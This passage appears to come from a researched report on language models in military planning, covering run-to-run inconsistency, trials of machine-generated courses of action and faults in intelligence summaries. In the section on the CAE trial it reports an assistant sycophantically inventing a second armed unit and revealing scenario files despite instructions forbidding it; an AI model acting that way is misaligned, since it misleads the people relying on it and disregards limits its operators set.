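Both birthplaces in the Feynman test are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but Yuan and colleagues show that rounding can also change whether an answer is right. They ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. The 9-point variation was the worst case, and on a larger set of mathematics problems the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point.

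### Wording and order

The model computes its scores from the whole prompt, so a different wording changes the calculation from the first token on, even with a fixed seed and a perfectly repeatable server. The prompt also contains more than the user typed. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory and the available tools among what may differ between two apparently identical requests. If a new patrol report reaches the file store after one officer asks a question, a second officer who asks the same question may rightly get a different answer.

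The order in which options are listed can also affect a model's answer, which is a problem for a staff that asks it to compare courses of action. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) randomly shuffled the options in every multiple-choice question. On two-option questions about arms control, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still picked the second option 65% of the time. This was the worst case, and position made much less difference in the other subject areas.

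### The same crisis, twenty times

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested the consistency of open-ended military advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, Chinese militia boats harass an American destroyer that has a mechanical fault, and they fire on a helicopter bringing it more security personnel. Each model had to advise the president in a short paragraph. It answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers repeated this 20 times per model.

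Comparing free text is harder than counting multiple-choice answers, because two paragraphs can use different words for the same plan. The researchers used BERTScore, which works roughly as follows:

1. A separate language model turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context.
2. Software matches each token with the most similar one in the other text.
3. It combines the similarities into one score, near 1 for texts with the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones.

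The inconsistency score is 1 minus this number, averaged over all 190 pairs that 20 answers can form.

To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter the answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning. The check is reasonable, but the measure may work differently on plans than on answers to general questions. One pair of Claude's answers that scored exactly 0.25 looks nearly interchangeable. Both propose a statement of regret, talks and no change in the military presence, and they differ mainly in the navy's orders.

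All five models scored well above that point. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. One pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, contained two different policies that a president could follow. The first was to withdraw the destroyer for repairs and send no more personnel to Taiwan for the time being. The second was to allow crews to use flares and sound cannons against the militia and to spend $200 million on automated defences.

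Lower temperatures made the four OpenAI models more consistent, but even at T = 0.2 their answers differed more than synonyms or rearranged sentences would explain. The researchers also set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt. They left Claude out of this test because its developer did not promise repeatable output at that setting. Twenty rewordings with the same meaning produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at T = 0.2, and somewhat less for GPT-4. Changing the crisis, the country or the model's role produced more inconsistency, about as much as sampling at T = 0.6 to 0.8, and more than that for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

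The paper's abstract states the result more strongly, saying that for most of the models, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. The detailed results support this only if the larger changes count as equivalent and are compared with a low or moderate temperature. Those changes may not be equivalent, since a good adviser might well recommend something different for Greece and Turkey than for the United States and China. The researchers concede that knowledge of the particular settings may have affected the answers. Rewording alone never caused as much inconsistency as sampling at T = 1.0, and some of the differences at temperature zero may also have come from the servers. Even so, an operator who sets the temperature to zero can't count on getting the same advice for two differently worded questions.

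### Newer models

All five of those models are now old. Later tests are related but don't repeat the open-ended experiment. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and Scale AI (the Thunderforge contractor), gave eight models 9,514 multiple-choice prompts about nuclear policy, five times each. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On prompts about how to respond in a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

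The options appeared in a new order each time, so these figures combine the effects of sampling and option order. Agreement also depended heavily on the question. When the prompt asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the five answers agreed 99% of the time, and the shared answer was almost always no.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested more recent models on a much simpler choice, between a sure payment in play money and an even chance of 20 units or nothing. They raised the sure payment from 5 to 15 units and looked for the point at which the model switched to it. Then they reworded the question in 37 ways, and in 31 others added a sentence that should not affect the choice. Leaving aside the most extreme fifth of the variants, the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move at all, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash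 moved by less than 0.01. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by about 0.9. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its own figures measure variation, and Opus 5 has the highest.)

Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models give steady answers because they calculate the average payoff, which has one correct value however the question is phrased. Results from their more realistic scenarios fit this explanation. When the prompt included a fixed consequence for a low result, such as the closure of a bridge, changes to the prompt moved the answer by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the prompt didn't indicate whether to aim for the highest number or be cautious. The choice of a crossing site often resembles the second case, because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept for an earlier crossing. If the prompt leaves this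 out, the model may assume a different level of risk on each run.

### Changes of model

Replacing the model changes all its scores at once, which can change its recommendation. Mikaelson and colleagues tested successive OpenAI models and found that GPT-4.1 switched from gambling to the sure payment when the payment reached 7.57 units, while GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29. Offered a sure 8 units, the older model would usually take them and the newer one would usually gamble. A staff used to cautious advice from GPT-4.1 would get bolder advice from GPT-5.1, possibly under the same product name.

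According to Hydari and Iqbal, a seed does not control hidden conditions such as the model's version and routing, which is the choice of which model or server handles a request. Routing can send two questions in one conversation to different models, as the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 do with some requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that even when the model stays the same, a new GPU type, driver or software library can change the rounding in the model's calculations.

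Sampling makes answers vary from day to day around the same average, but a new version of the model can change that average. A staff can distinguish these effects only if it repeatedly asks a fixed set of questions before and after the change and records which version answered. Developers often let programmers request a dated version, and Shrivastava and colleagues list the versions they used, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024. Someone using a chat window may see only the name "ChatGPT".

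### Small differences over many steps

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one. In the Feynman test, a small change in rounding altered one word, and the model then generated the rest of that answer from a different text. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so such differences can grow larger. Across Yuan and colleagues' twelve set-ups, output length on the competition problems had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models and about 100 to 200 for the two ordinary models. Part of that gap arises because the test let the reasoning models write sixteen times as much.

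Differences can also grow when an agent acts on what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes text, software reads it as an action, and the result of that action goes into the next prompt. Suppose an agent is drafting COAs for the brigade. In one run it searches the file store for "crossing sites", and in another it searches for "bridges". The second search doesn't return the survey of the northern ford, so the agent never considers the ford, and nothing in the finished draft shows that the ford is missing.

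If two runs have a chance s of taking the same action at each step, the chance that they still match after n steps is sⁿ. Over twenty steps, that chance is about 36% if s is 95% and about 82% if s is 99%. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that runs never converge again after they diverge. Real runs sometimes converge again, for instance when both searches find the same document, so the final results may match more often than this.

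Two small civilian tests found this kind of variation. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent tested a car's infotainment system, running each of six tasks five times. Three tasks gave the same result every time, but the one that required the most interactions, switching on a Wi-Fi access point, ended in a pass, a defect or an error depending on the run. In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. Its average quality score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A military staff could therefore receive an accurate average from a vendor and still not know whether the agent would complete a particular task on a given run.

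### Human staffs vary too

Two officers given the same order will often draft different plans, so variation alone is a weak argument against using a model. People may even vary more than models. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares models with human participants in business experiments, and in one example the human decisions were spread widely while the models' answers clustered on a few options. That spread is between different people, so it does not show how often one person would change an answer when asked again. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and Shrivastava and colleagues compared models only with one another, so neither study shows that a model is less consistent than an officer.

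When one officer wants to cross at the ford and another at the bridge, the commander can hear both and ask what each of them knows. A model's alternative answers stay hidden unless somebody repeats the question. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because it can give reasons for conflicting answers. Jensen and colleagues had their models give a short rationale with every answer, and runs of the same prompt came with reasons whether or not they chose a nuclear threat. An officer who already prefers the bridge can also repeat the question until the model recommends it, then present the result as independent support.

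Variation is useful when a staff is looking for ideas, and *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against forcing models to be deterministic. In the third step of the planning process, five runs that produce three distinct courses of action are more useful than five copies of one. Variation is a defect when the staff asks how many hours a column needs to reach the river, because that question has one right answer for a given route and speed. A sensible operator would therefore use different settings for the two tasks.

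### Consistent and wrong

At a low temperature, a model that fills in a bridge's missing load limit with the most likely number will give the same number nearly every time, so repeating the question does not expose the guess. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times on exam questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Each model's total score varied very little, with standard deviations below 0.6 percentage points. Weaknesses such as misreading restrictive wording were just as stable.

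A model that answers consistently isn't necessarily cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its responses.

A staff that tests a model by repeating one prompt can also overestimate the model's consistency. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models asked to pick out genes from scientific data returned identical lists on every repeat. When the researchers slightly shifted the request's emphasis, for example from selecting genes to ranking them, the overlap between lists fell as low as 0.15, where 1 means one list contains all of the other. Some technical checks treat disagreement between runs as a sign of possible error, so they will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

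## How often are machine-generated courses of action unworkable, and why?

A model can recommend the northern ford on every run and still produce an invalid plan, for example one in which the tanks arrive an hour late. Trials of machine-generated courses of action (COAs) have found very different shares of valid plans. In US Air Force trials in 2025, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, while another tool reached 97% on a different task, on which human teams reached 48%. It is unclear from the Air Force's accounts whether either tool was a language model. The tests below that used a known language model measured other things, such as points in a simulated battle, and don't show what share of plans would have failed.

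### COA-GPT, an early experiment

COA-GPT is a program from the US Army Research Laboratory that has a language model write a COA in seconds. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The design is still a clear example of how a model's text becomes orders to units:

1. A standing prompt tells the model that it is assisting a commander. It includes short excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks.
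2. The user adds the mission, the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit, with its type, identification number and map coordinates. In one version the model also receives a satellite image with the units marked on it.
3. The model writes a name for the plan, a description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. It can choose between two commands: move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
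4. Software turns these commands into instructions for a simulator. Each unit follows its first command until the battle ends or somebody issues a new COA.

The prompt also requires the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, four of the five tests that a staff applies to its own drafts. The same model writes the plan and the explanation, so the explanation doesn't serve as a check. For the fifth test, completeness, the prompt requires only that every friendly unit has a command, and it doesn't mention supporting or supply tasks.

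The sample plan in the prompt contains two mistakes. It uses a command that is not on the permitted list, and it gives an infantry unit's identification number in an order for an aviation unit. Goecks and Waytowich report no harm from these mistakes, but an officer reading such a plan for its tactics could easily miss a wrong ten-digit number.

The simulator was StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game researchers had modified to represent an Army training scenario called Operation TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The 17 enemy units defended the crossings from fixed positions, except for one aviation unit that flew a fixed patrol. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each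 retreat over a bridge.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the program and simulated each plan ten times. They compared the scores with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and two reinforcement-learning methods, in which software learns by trial and error. One of these methods had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The game is mostly deterministic, so runs of the same plan tend to end alike, and the 50 runs for each version are closer to five independent observations than to 50.

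Without human comments, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the learning methods, and the version with the image scored about the same as they did. Human comments raised both scores, and the best version came within 3.4% of the expert's average. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did and destroyed about as many enemy units, so its higher total must have come largely from the points for crossing bridges. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses arose because each unit kept its first order, whereas the expert and the learning methods could redirect units throughout the battle.

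A commander could reject such a plan as unacceptable despite its score, because the scoring gives equal weight to losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions by language models, warns more broadly that plans optimised for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat mistakes of attrition warfare, and that the usual scores leave out legal and ethical limits.

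Every plan received the same two human comments, regardless of its content. The first was an instruction to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation units. The second was to send only the scout to the bridge farthest from the rest and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. Scores rose and varied less after each comment, which is good evidence that the model could follow a correction, but not that a reviewer would have noticed what needed correcting. The mission prompt also included no weather or fuel constraints and no deadline, so no plan could fail for violating them.

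The Army has kept developing COA-GPT, which was part of a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Users can now draw their intentions on a shared map, and researchers can swap in new models without rebuilding the rest of the program. The article describes planning times falling from days or hours to seconds, but gives no figure for how many of the plans the soldiers considered workable.

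### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners more directly, in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025. Each lasted about two weeks, during which company and Air Force programmers built or adapted tools for the task. The scenarios were unclassified so that companies could take part.

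In DASH-1, US and Canadian personnel worked through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial analysis, which found that the staff made decisions seven times as fast with the tools, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the scenario with AI came second. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that machine errors were "on par with human error" but gave no rate for either. If the rates were equal, the staff also produced three times as many invalid solutions with the tools.

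DASH-2, held in the summer, had a narrower task called "match effectors", choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. The main account of the results comes from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project. He said that human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

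Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general's example was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud. Infrared sensors detect heat, and thick cloud blocks much of it before it reaches the weapon. The headline calls such faults hallucinations, but this plan could have been unworkable without containing any false statement. The weapon may have existed, been in range and suited the target on a clear day. A reader can catch the problem only by knowing both the forecast and how the weapon is guided.

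In the Air Force's own article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

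If one change would have fixed more than 20 of the 30 percentage points of invalid output, one flaw caused more than two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Asking the tool for ten COAs instead of three would have given little protection, because many of the extra plans would have had the same flaw. The volume of output also makes a moderate error rate matter more. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and at 70% validity about 90 of those would be unworkable. Some of the 300 may also have been too similar for a staff to accept as separate COAs.

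Henley's "on par" assessment and General Claude's warning could both be right if human planners made as many mistakes, but neither gives the human error rate. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the factors and checks. That explanation is consistent with a flaw that one change could fix. It also means that DASH-2 tested prototypes, and a finished product could do better.

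### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third trial, in September 2025, covered a wider range of problems. Planners from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an air strike, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part with their tools. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, and the tools took less than a minute. The human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were valid.

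The first percentage is the best tool's score, while the second appears to describe the human planners as a whole. Some of a top scorer's lead is usually luck. If all seven tools produced valid plans 90% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 29 out of 30, or 97%. Henley doesn't give the number of plans, the other tools' scores or the criteria for validity, so nobody outside the project can tell how much of the 97% is luck. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team.

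The human planners also worked under difficult conditions, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project by then, describes in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the planners' normal training, gave them one hour and kept them under stress. Most of the planners knew air operations but not the other fields involved. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners normally used classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. The 48% is therefore not evidence that an experienced staff gets half its plans wrong on familiar work.

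Some of these conditions applied to the software too. It had no experience of joint operations and received the same briefing as the planners, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to tables of missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered the figures under pressure, but the best tools did not make these errors. Staffs in a real crisis also work under stress with information they have just received, so this advantage would probably carry over to operations.

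The best tool had help that the planners lacked, because its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and, in Ohlund's words, "translated all the narratives". The reported time of less than a minute covers generating the COAs, and neither article states how long the preparation took. In a real operation the enemy moves and new reports arrive in different formats, so somebody would have to repeat at least part of this work. If nobody did, the tool might score well below 97%.

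Weather, the source of the best-known fault in DASH-2, was not a main subject of DASH-3 either. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay by hand, a practice called white carding. A planner or tool told that an airfield is closed has an easier task than one that must work out from a forecast that a particular sensor will not see its target. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved the problem from DASH-2.

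Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations. Henley's article describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant output, which would include invalid COAs, and even the best tool produced some of those. The team must have meant something narrower, perhaps invented units or facts. Neither article gives the number of outputs the team checked. If a check of n outputs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 outputs and 0.3% for 1,000.

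Even at 97% validity, a set of ten COAs has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of containing at least one unworkable plan, if errors are independent. Generating COAs is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can execute. If software did all 13 steps with 97% reliability each, and nobody corrected its errors, about 67% of the plans would be error-free. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that they were meant to become parts of a larger system. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the planners a good starting point.

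### Were the DASH tools language models?

It is unclear from the Air Force's published accounts whether the tools in the three trials used language models. Breaking Defense describes the tools in DASH-1 as agentic AI, but not every agent runs on a language model. The report on DASH-2 mentions algorithms and "microservices", small programs that each do one job in a larger system. In the account of DASH-3, Henley discusses the risk of hallucinations in language models and says developers designed their tools to reduce it. This suggests that at least one tool used a language model, but Henley doesn't identify the tool that scored 97%.

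The distinction affects how far the results carry over. Conventional software can match weapons to targets by searching the combinations and discarding any that break a rule. It would produce thousands of options quickly and never get a range from its table wrong, but it would propose the infrared weapon regardless of cloud if its programmers had left out a rule about it. A language model might mention the cloud without being told to, because its training text includes a great deal about weather and sensors, and then get the range wrong. Some tools may have used a language model to read the briefing and conventional software to compute the options.

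McKinsey partner David Ware says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that only generative AI hallucinates, but all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias. The fault in DASH-2 shows that changing the type of software doesn't eliminate unworkable plans. But a staff that asks ChatGPT or Gemini for a course of action cannot use the DASH-3 result to assume validity near 97%.

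### A trial with known language models

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant in a simulation where participants had to protect an industrial site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Most of the team works for CAE, a simulation company, and one member works for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. OpenAI's o1 wrote the overall plan, the faster o1-mini turned it into a next step whenever something happened, and GPT-4o answered questions. The assistant could also retrieve text from US Army training manuals.

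The researchers read the logs but did not measure accuracy. Most of the advice looked credible to them, but they also found clear mistakes. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, next to the access road, although there was water to the north and its prompt did not give the entrance's location. On other occasions it acknowledged that it lacked this information. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its prompt listed only one. Price and colleagues link this answer to sycophancy. A COA that relied on a second armed unit would have failed when someone tried to send that unit.

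The assistant also disclosed threats before they occurred. It had access to the scenario's configuration files and sometimes revealed their contents, even after the researchers changed its prompt to forbid this. Such leaks can make a plan look better than it is, because a model with access to the enemy's next move can write a COA that succeeds in the simulator but would be impossible to write in a real operation.

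Ten CAE employees without military experience each did an easy version of the task with five threats and a hard version with fourteen, once with the assistant and once without. In the hard version, they investigated 67% of the threats with the assistant and 84% without it, a difference of about two threats. They resolved about 41% with it and 42% without it. The assistant had no data on where the units were, so it could not base its priorities on distance. Reading its text also took attention away from the map. Results from ten novices on a simple task are weak evidence about a trained staff, which might use good advice better and dismiss bad advice sooner. The models are also about two years old. Still, the trial shows that mostly credible advice does not always improve the result.

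### Army, NATO and academic tests

Military organisations have announced more trials than they have published results. On 20 October 2026 the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps, which commands several divisions, had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), which relays the announcement, gives no scores for the plans. Noll and McConnell's *Designing AI Integration* describes how students at the Army's Command and General Staff School experiment with generative AI on unclassified material. NATO has tested AI assistance for air command, and Price and colleagues report that it made producing air plans considerably more efficient. Efficiency is a different measure from validity, as the ten COAs produced in eight seconds showed.

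Academic studies are more open about their methods, but they rely on games. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) built a wargame agent in which a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu chose objectives, while fixed rules determined how to reach them. The paper concludes from its results that language models are at an early stage in strategic reasoning. That conclusion rests on one model from 2025 or earlier. Newer models reason much better in general, but a new test would be needed to show whether they also write better military plans.

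*IFPV* (2026), which proposes a system for generating and checking plans, gives a useful list of what goes wrong when a prompt is long and contains many constraints:

- actions that conflict, such as two columns on the same narrow road at the same hour;
- use of resources that the force does not have, like the second armed unit in the CAE trial;
- manoeuvres that are physically impossible;
- confident judgements that miss a risk along a unit's route.

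A model that generates text by predicting likely words can be expected to produce some unworkable plans. For example, it might give plausible departure and arrival times for a tank that could not cover the distance in that time. Reasoning models should make fewer of these mistakes, but only if they have the right numbers. The CAE assistant could not account for distances it did not have, and the tool in DASH-2 could not allow for cloud if its developers had not included weather among the factors.

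### A plan that reads well

The following constructed example returns to the brigade at the river. Suppose the commander wants the lead battalion across before sunrise, and a model proposes this COA:

> The lead tank battalion leaves its assembly area at 02:00, starts crossing the northern ford at 04:00 and finishes before sunrise. At 03:45 attack helicopters strike the enemy artillery east of the river, then stay overhead for an hour to protect the tanks. A drone with an infrared camera watches the enemy reserve throughout and warns of any move towards the ford. The plan is feasible because the brigade has the units, fuel and time required.

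All the units exist, and it makes tactical sense to suppress the artillery first, then cross in the dark and watch for a counterattack. The plan ends with the claim that it passes the first screening test, which an officer can check only against other documents in the file.

| What the plan requires | What the file contains | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion starts crossing at 04:00 and finishes before sunrise | The route is 60 km, and the column averages 20 km/h at night. The ford takes one vehicle a minute, and the battalion has 120. Sunrise is at 06:10. | The first vehicle arrives at 05:00, and the last is across at 07:00 |
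| The helicopters stay for an hour | Their base is 180 km from the target. They can fly 400 km on their fuel, at 200 km/h. | The return trip uses 360 km of range, which leaves 12 minutes over the target |
| The drone watches the reserve throughout | The drone flies at 3,000 metres. The forecast is for thick cloud at 800 metres until 08:00. | The camera does not see the ground |

A feasibility check exposes all three faults, because each requires time, fuel or visibility that the brigade does not have. The faults also make one another worse. The helicopters would have to leave at 03:57, more than an hour before the first tank reaches the river, and the battalion would still be crossing in daylight with nobody watching the enemy reserve. A simulator like the one in the COA-GPT experiment could expose the late arrival if it used realistic speeds, but it would miss the other two faults unless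 it also modeled fuel and weather.

The timing is easy to fix. If the battalion leaves at 01:00, it reaches the ford at 04:00 and finishes at 06:00, ten minutes before sunrise. But a single broken-down tank in the ford could use up those ten minutes, and the commander may find the risk unacceptable.

The other repairs must be checked against other tests. The helicopters could stay longer if they refuelled near the river, but the COA would be incomplete unless it stated who brings the fuel forward and who guards it. The drone could see the reserve if it flew below the cloud, but the enemy could then shoot at it more easily. Whether the warning is worth the likely loss of the drone is a question of acceptability, which the staff can't settle by looking at the tables in the file. If the staff then asks for an alternative and the model returns the same plan with a departure at 00:45, the second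 COA is probably feasible, but it isn't distinguishable from the first.

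## What goes wrong when a model summarises intelligence?

The staff could find the faults in that plan because its file contained the forecast, the route and the fuel figures. Much of the information in such a file comes from intelligence reports, which often arrive faster than anyone can read them, so a staff may ask a model to summarise them. The summary does the most damage when it leaves out details readers need to judge how far to trust a report, such as who observed the event, when, and how sure they were.

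### What a summary has to preserve

The rules for US intelligence analysts are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under the directive, an analyst has to give the reader:

- the source: where the information came from, and whether that source had access to it;
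- its reliability: how accurate and complete the information is, whether the source has a motive or bias, and whether the enemy may be practising deception;
- the date: how old the information is and whether it still holds;
- likelihood and confidence: how probable an event is, and how good the grounds are for that estimate.

The analyst also has to separate what the sources reported from assumptions and conclusions. ICD 203 gives two sets of terms for likelihood, with a fixed probability range for each term, and strongly discourages mixing terms from the two sets.

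| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. The chance of heads on a fair coin is 50%, and anyone can have high confidence in that figure. An analyst who knows almost nothing about the enemy commander might also put the chance of an attack tonight at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change it completely. To prevent this confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

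Concern about how intelligence products express uncertainty is much older than language models. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent recalls an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The drafters had to decide how likely an attack was and then find words that would convey their "exact judgment" to the reader. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction used confidence language without explaining it. After that failure and the September 2001 attacks, Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

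### Three reports and a bad summary

In this constructed example, it is 06:00 on 12 May, and the brigade at the river has three reports about enemy armour.

> Signals intercept, 11 May, 22:10. Partly unreadable radio call at 21:40 between two unidentified speakers. One may have said tanks were moving to the northern ford. Low confidence in the translation.
>
> Satellite image, 10 May, 18:00. About 30 armoured vehicles under trees, 12 km east of the river.
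>
> Local news site, 12 May, 01:30. Tanks are heading for the northern ford, according to a recording of a radio call at 21:40 last night, which a listener posted online.

A model turns them into this summary:

> Two independent sources confirm that the 4th Tank Battalion is moving to the northern ford. Imagery shows about 30 armoured vehicles 12 km east of the river.

The summary contains four errors, and each affects all three levels of situational awareness.

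| Error | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost uncertainty: "may have said" becomes "confirm" | The officer never learns that the call was partly unreadable | A possible movement looks like an established one | The staff expects tanks at the ford and may give up a good crossing site |
| Circular reporting: one call counts as two sources | The officer sees two observations instead of one | The movement seems more probable than the evidence allows | The staff prepares for this case and neglects others |
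| Stale information: the image is 36 hours old | The officer places the vehicles where they were the evening before last | The armour seems not to have reached the ford yet | The staff calculates its arrival time from the wrong starting point |
| Invented fact: no report names a unit | A battalion appears that nobody has observed | The officer looks up that battalion's strength and equipment and applies them to this force | The staff predicts the behaviour of the wrong unit |

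Circular reporting occurs when information from one source comes back through another channel and seems to confirm itself. Suppose that before any report the staff puts the chance that tanks are moving to the ford at 20%, and that such a call is three times as probable when the tanks are moving as when they are not. One call raises the chance to 43%, which ICD 203 classes as "unlikely". If the staff counts the news item as a second source, the chance rises to 69%, which ICD 203 classes as "likely". The shared time of 21:40 shows that both reports describe the same call. If the news site had left out the time and the recording, neither a model nor an officer could have detected the repetition from the text.

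The age of the image matters because the armoured vehicles may have moved since it was taken. In three hours at 20 km/h, the speed of the brigade's own column, they could drive up to 60 km from the wood.

A faithful summary is possible:

> One partly unreadable radio call at 21:40 on 11 May may have mentioned tanks moving to the northern ford. A news report is based on the same call. About 30 armoured vehicles were 12 km east of the river at 18:00 on 10 May, and no later report gives their position.

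The good summary is nearly twice as long as the bad one, so an officer who asks for two lines makes the model more likely to drop the details that ICD 203 requires.

### Tests on intelligence and situation reports

There is little published evidence on intelligence material itself. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested the models of that time on intelligence analysis. It found that they summarised well and wrote good reports from a given set of evidence, but had trouble with deeper reasoning. It also found that common automatic scores, which compare the wording of two texts, were unusually high even between reports from different datasets, because the reports share so much vocabulary. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a summary is faithful.

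*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on analysing publicly available information, describes a test in which models produced structured drafts for the early stages of an analyst's work. None wrote an acceptable report when given the harder task of identifying who was behind a complex cyberattack. The survey found no paper that measured whether decisions improve when people use AI-assisted intelligence.

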